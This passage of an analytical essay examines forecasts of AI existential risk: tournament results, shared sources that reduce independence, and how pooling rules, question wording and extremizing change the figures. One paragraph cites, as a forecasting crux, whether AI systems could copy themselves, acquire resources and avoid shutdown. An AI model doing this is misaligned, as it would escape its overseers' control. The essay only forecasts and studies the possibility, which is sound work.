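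*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that forecasters may instead have failed to converge because they mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Ideal Bayesians should have moved towards each other after sharing their best arguments for four months. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. If they were projecting their own views onto others, pivoting would have underestimated how much private evidence they had.

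Some of the short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

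Over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants' accuracy had no clear relation to their beliefs about long-run risks. So we can't yet use the short-run results to decide whether the experts' 3% for 2100 deserves more weight than the other group's figure.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

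The institute then tested whether a longer and more focused exchange would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 and brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

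Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion explained little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the political and public response to AI that spring.

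The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

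General progress in AI mattered less than one might expect. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing about the risk from seeing AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates by 2030. The concerned group similarly cared whether leading alignment researchers would change their minds. If both groups follow their peers, a later shift in the median may come from a few people who saw new evidence and many others who trusted them.

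The headline figures understate how much the sceptics and the concerned group agreed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so a panel asked that question would have looked close to consensus.

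### Common sources

Several of these forecasts have the same sources, so they are less independent than the number of people suggests.

The most direct case is the 2022 tournament's background notes on AI extinction, which listed seven earlier estimates: 5%, 10%, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Anyone who adjusted from this list would have started near 5%. The list could have pulled the AI experts' median towards that number, though the superforecasters saw the same list and ended at 0.38%. We can't tell how much it mattered without a group that never saw it.

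Carlsmith's argument was another common source. The same notes cited his estimate, and one participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into a version of his argument. A sceptic in the 2023 project also went through his steps and got about a hundredth of their previous forecast. They distrusted such a low number, so they only halved their forecast. All these forecasts therefore share any gaps in his list of steps.

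The studies also drew on overlapping communities. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. For the 2023 project, staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the concerned participants and helped choose the sceptics' reading. The concerned participants' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who came to the subject in different ways. This doesn't make them wrong, since people who take a risk seriously are more likely to study it.

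The sceptics all came from the 2022 tournament, and the organizers picked them partly because their forecasts of AI extinction were below 1%. Citing the sceptics' 0.12% as confirmation of the superforecasters' 0.38% counts some of the same people twice.

The wording of a question can influence everyone at once. The tournament's organizers asked 912 college graduates about extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. In another survey of the US public, by Rethink Priorities, the median was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%.

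Experts have usually thought about the question before, so a change of format would probably affect them less, though nobody has shown how much less. People who think of percentages as running from 1 to 99 may find it hard to express a very small risk, and a list of rare accidents may make a large risk seem absurd. Surveying more people with the same form removes neither bias.

### One set of forecasts pooled three ways

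Rosenberg and colleagues list all 22 participants' forecasts, so we can pool them ourselves. The final forecasts range from 0.0001%, or one in a million, to 55%.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22, at the start | 14.4% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| All 22, at the end | 11.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Concerned group, at the end | 23.4% | 20% | 19% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.06% |

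The choice of pooling rule changes the pooled figure for the whole group by a factor of ten, but it hardly matters within the concerned group, whose members mostly gave fairly similar answers.

Whether the 22 participants became more or less worried as a group depends on the pooling rule. The arithmetic mean and median of their forecasts fell, but the geometric mean of the odds rose. It rose because two sceptics raised their forecasts from far below one in a million to that level, in one case to correct a typing error. Without those two changes, the geometric mean would have fallen too, to 0.7%. Such changes make no visible difference to the arithmetic mean.

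Leaving out these two raises the final geometric mean from 1.2% to 3.0%. Leaving out the two most worried participants instead lowers the arithmetic mean from 11.9% to 8.6%.

The median of 2.2% is halfway between the lowest forecast in the concerned group, 2.4%, and the highest among the sceptics, 2%. No other forecast lies between 2% and 9%, so one more recruit on either side could have moved the median a long way. The organizers chose the equal split between the groups, and it doesn't reflect how many experts hold each view. With twice as many sceptics as concerned participants, and the same opinions within each group, the mean would be 8% and the geometric mean 0.4%. With twice as many concerned participants as sceptics, they would be 16% and 3%.

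The full 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, converted the forecasts of AI extinction into annual risks. The mean was 0.12% a year, about 22 times the geometric mean of the odds (0.0055%), and the median was 0.013%. He left out seven forecasts of exactly zero. Even without them, the forecast at the 95th percentile was almost 500,000 times the one at the 5th.

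Which of the three results for the 22 participants to use depends on why their forecasts differ. If one camp is essentially right and we have no idea which, the mean of about 12% is the best figure. If everyone has read the same evidence and their errors are symmetric on the log-odds scale, 1.2% is better, but it depends heavily on whether two people really meant one in a million. I would publish neither figure alone, because the forecasts fall into two clusters, and 20% and 0.12% describe them better than any number in between.

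### Is there a case for extremizing?

None of the figures above was moved away from a baseline after pooling. Moving them would make sense if the forecasters had different private evidence, and there is some reason to think they do. An engineer may know how an unreleased system behaves, while a policy researcher may know how a regulator is likely to respond. The 2022 experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, which suggests that the experts used evidence the superforecasters missed or discounted.

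Some of that evidence is irrelevant to LEAP's conditional figures. An engineer's inside knowledge about how fast AI is progressing can't affect a forecast that already assumes rapid progress, but knowledge about how well safety methods work still can.

The 2023 project is the best evidence that people disagree mostly because they interpret the same information differently. If private evidence had caused most of the disagreement, weeks of exchanging arguments should have reduced it much more. The groups could summarize each other's positions well, and their remaining disagreement came largely from different starting points. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

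The 2022 results suggest the same. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from nuclear weapons and biology as high. A generally gloomy or cheerful outlook would produce this pattern, but private evidence about AI would not obviously do so.

This evidence isn't conclusive. A sceptic who understands an argument may still lack the experience that makes it convincing to a specialist. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they may be more stubborn than a typical panel.

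Even if we decided to extremize, we would need a baseline. Suppose every member of a large panel says 10%, and their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, so that the panel is worth about two independent forecasters. The pooled figure then depends on what the shared evidence supports by itself:

| Baseline | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% |

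Much of the disagreement between the two camps on AI catastrophe is about which baseline to use. A sceptic who considers how rarely civilizations face sudden destruction would choose a row near the top, which makes the panel's 10% look like strong evidence of danger. Someone who starts from the fate of less intelligent species might choose a row near the bottom and would have to treat the same 10% as reassuring.

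People who forecast AI risk by 2100 seem mostly to have read the same arguments, so I would not extremize their pooled figures. The case for extremizing is stronger for questions about AI a year or two ahead, where insiders may know things that others don't.

### Questions to ask about a pooled figure

1. **What has to happen, and by when?** Look for the number of deaths or the size of the loss, and check whether other kinds of harm also count.
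2. **Does the figure assume anything?** If it is conditional on fast progress or on no new regulation, quote the condition with it.
3. **Who answered?** Find out who chose the panel, how many people answered this particular question and how many dropped out.
4. **Which rule produced the number?** If the individual forecasts are public, try another rule. When the results differ by more than a factor of two or so, quote both and give the range of forecasts.
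5. **What had the members seen before they answered?** Earlier estimates, a common list of steps and each other's forecasts all make their agreement less informative.
6. **Do the members know different things, or do they read the same things differently?** Written reasons are the best guide. If there are none, treat the figure as a summary of opinion.
7. **Has anyone adjusted the result?** Ask for the baseline and the factor, and for the figure before the adjustment.
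8. **Would a different form have produced a different answer?** For small risks, look for a version of the question that used odds as well as percentages.
9. **Is the figure independent of the others quoted beside it?** Check for the same participants, the same organizers and the same background reading before counting it as a second opinion.
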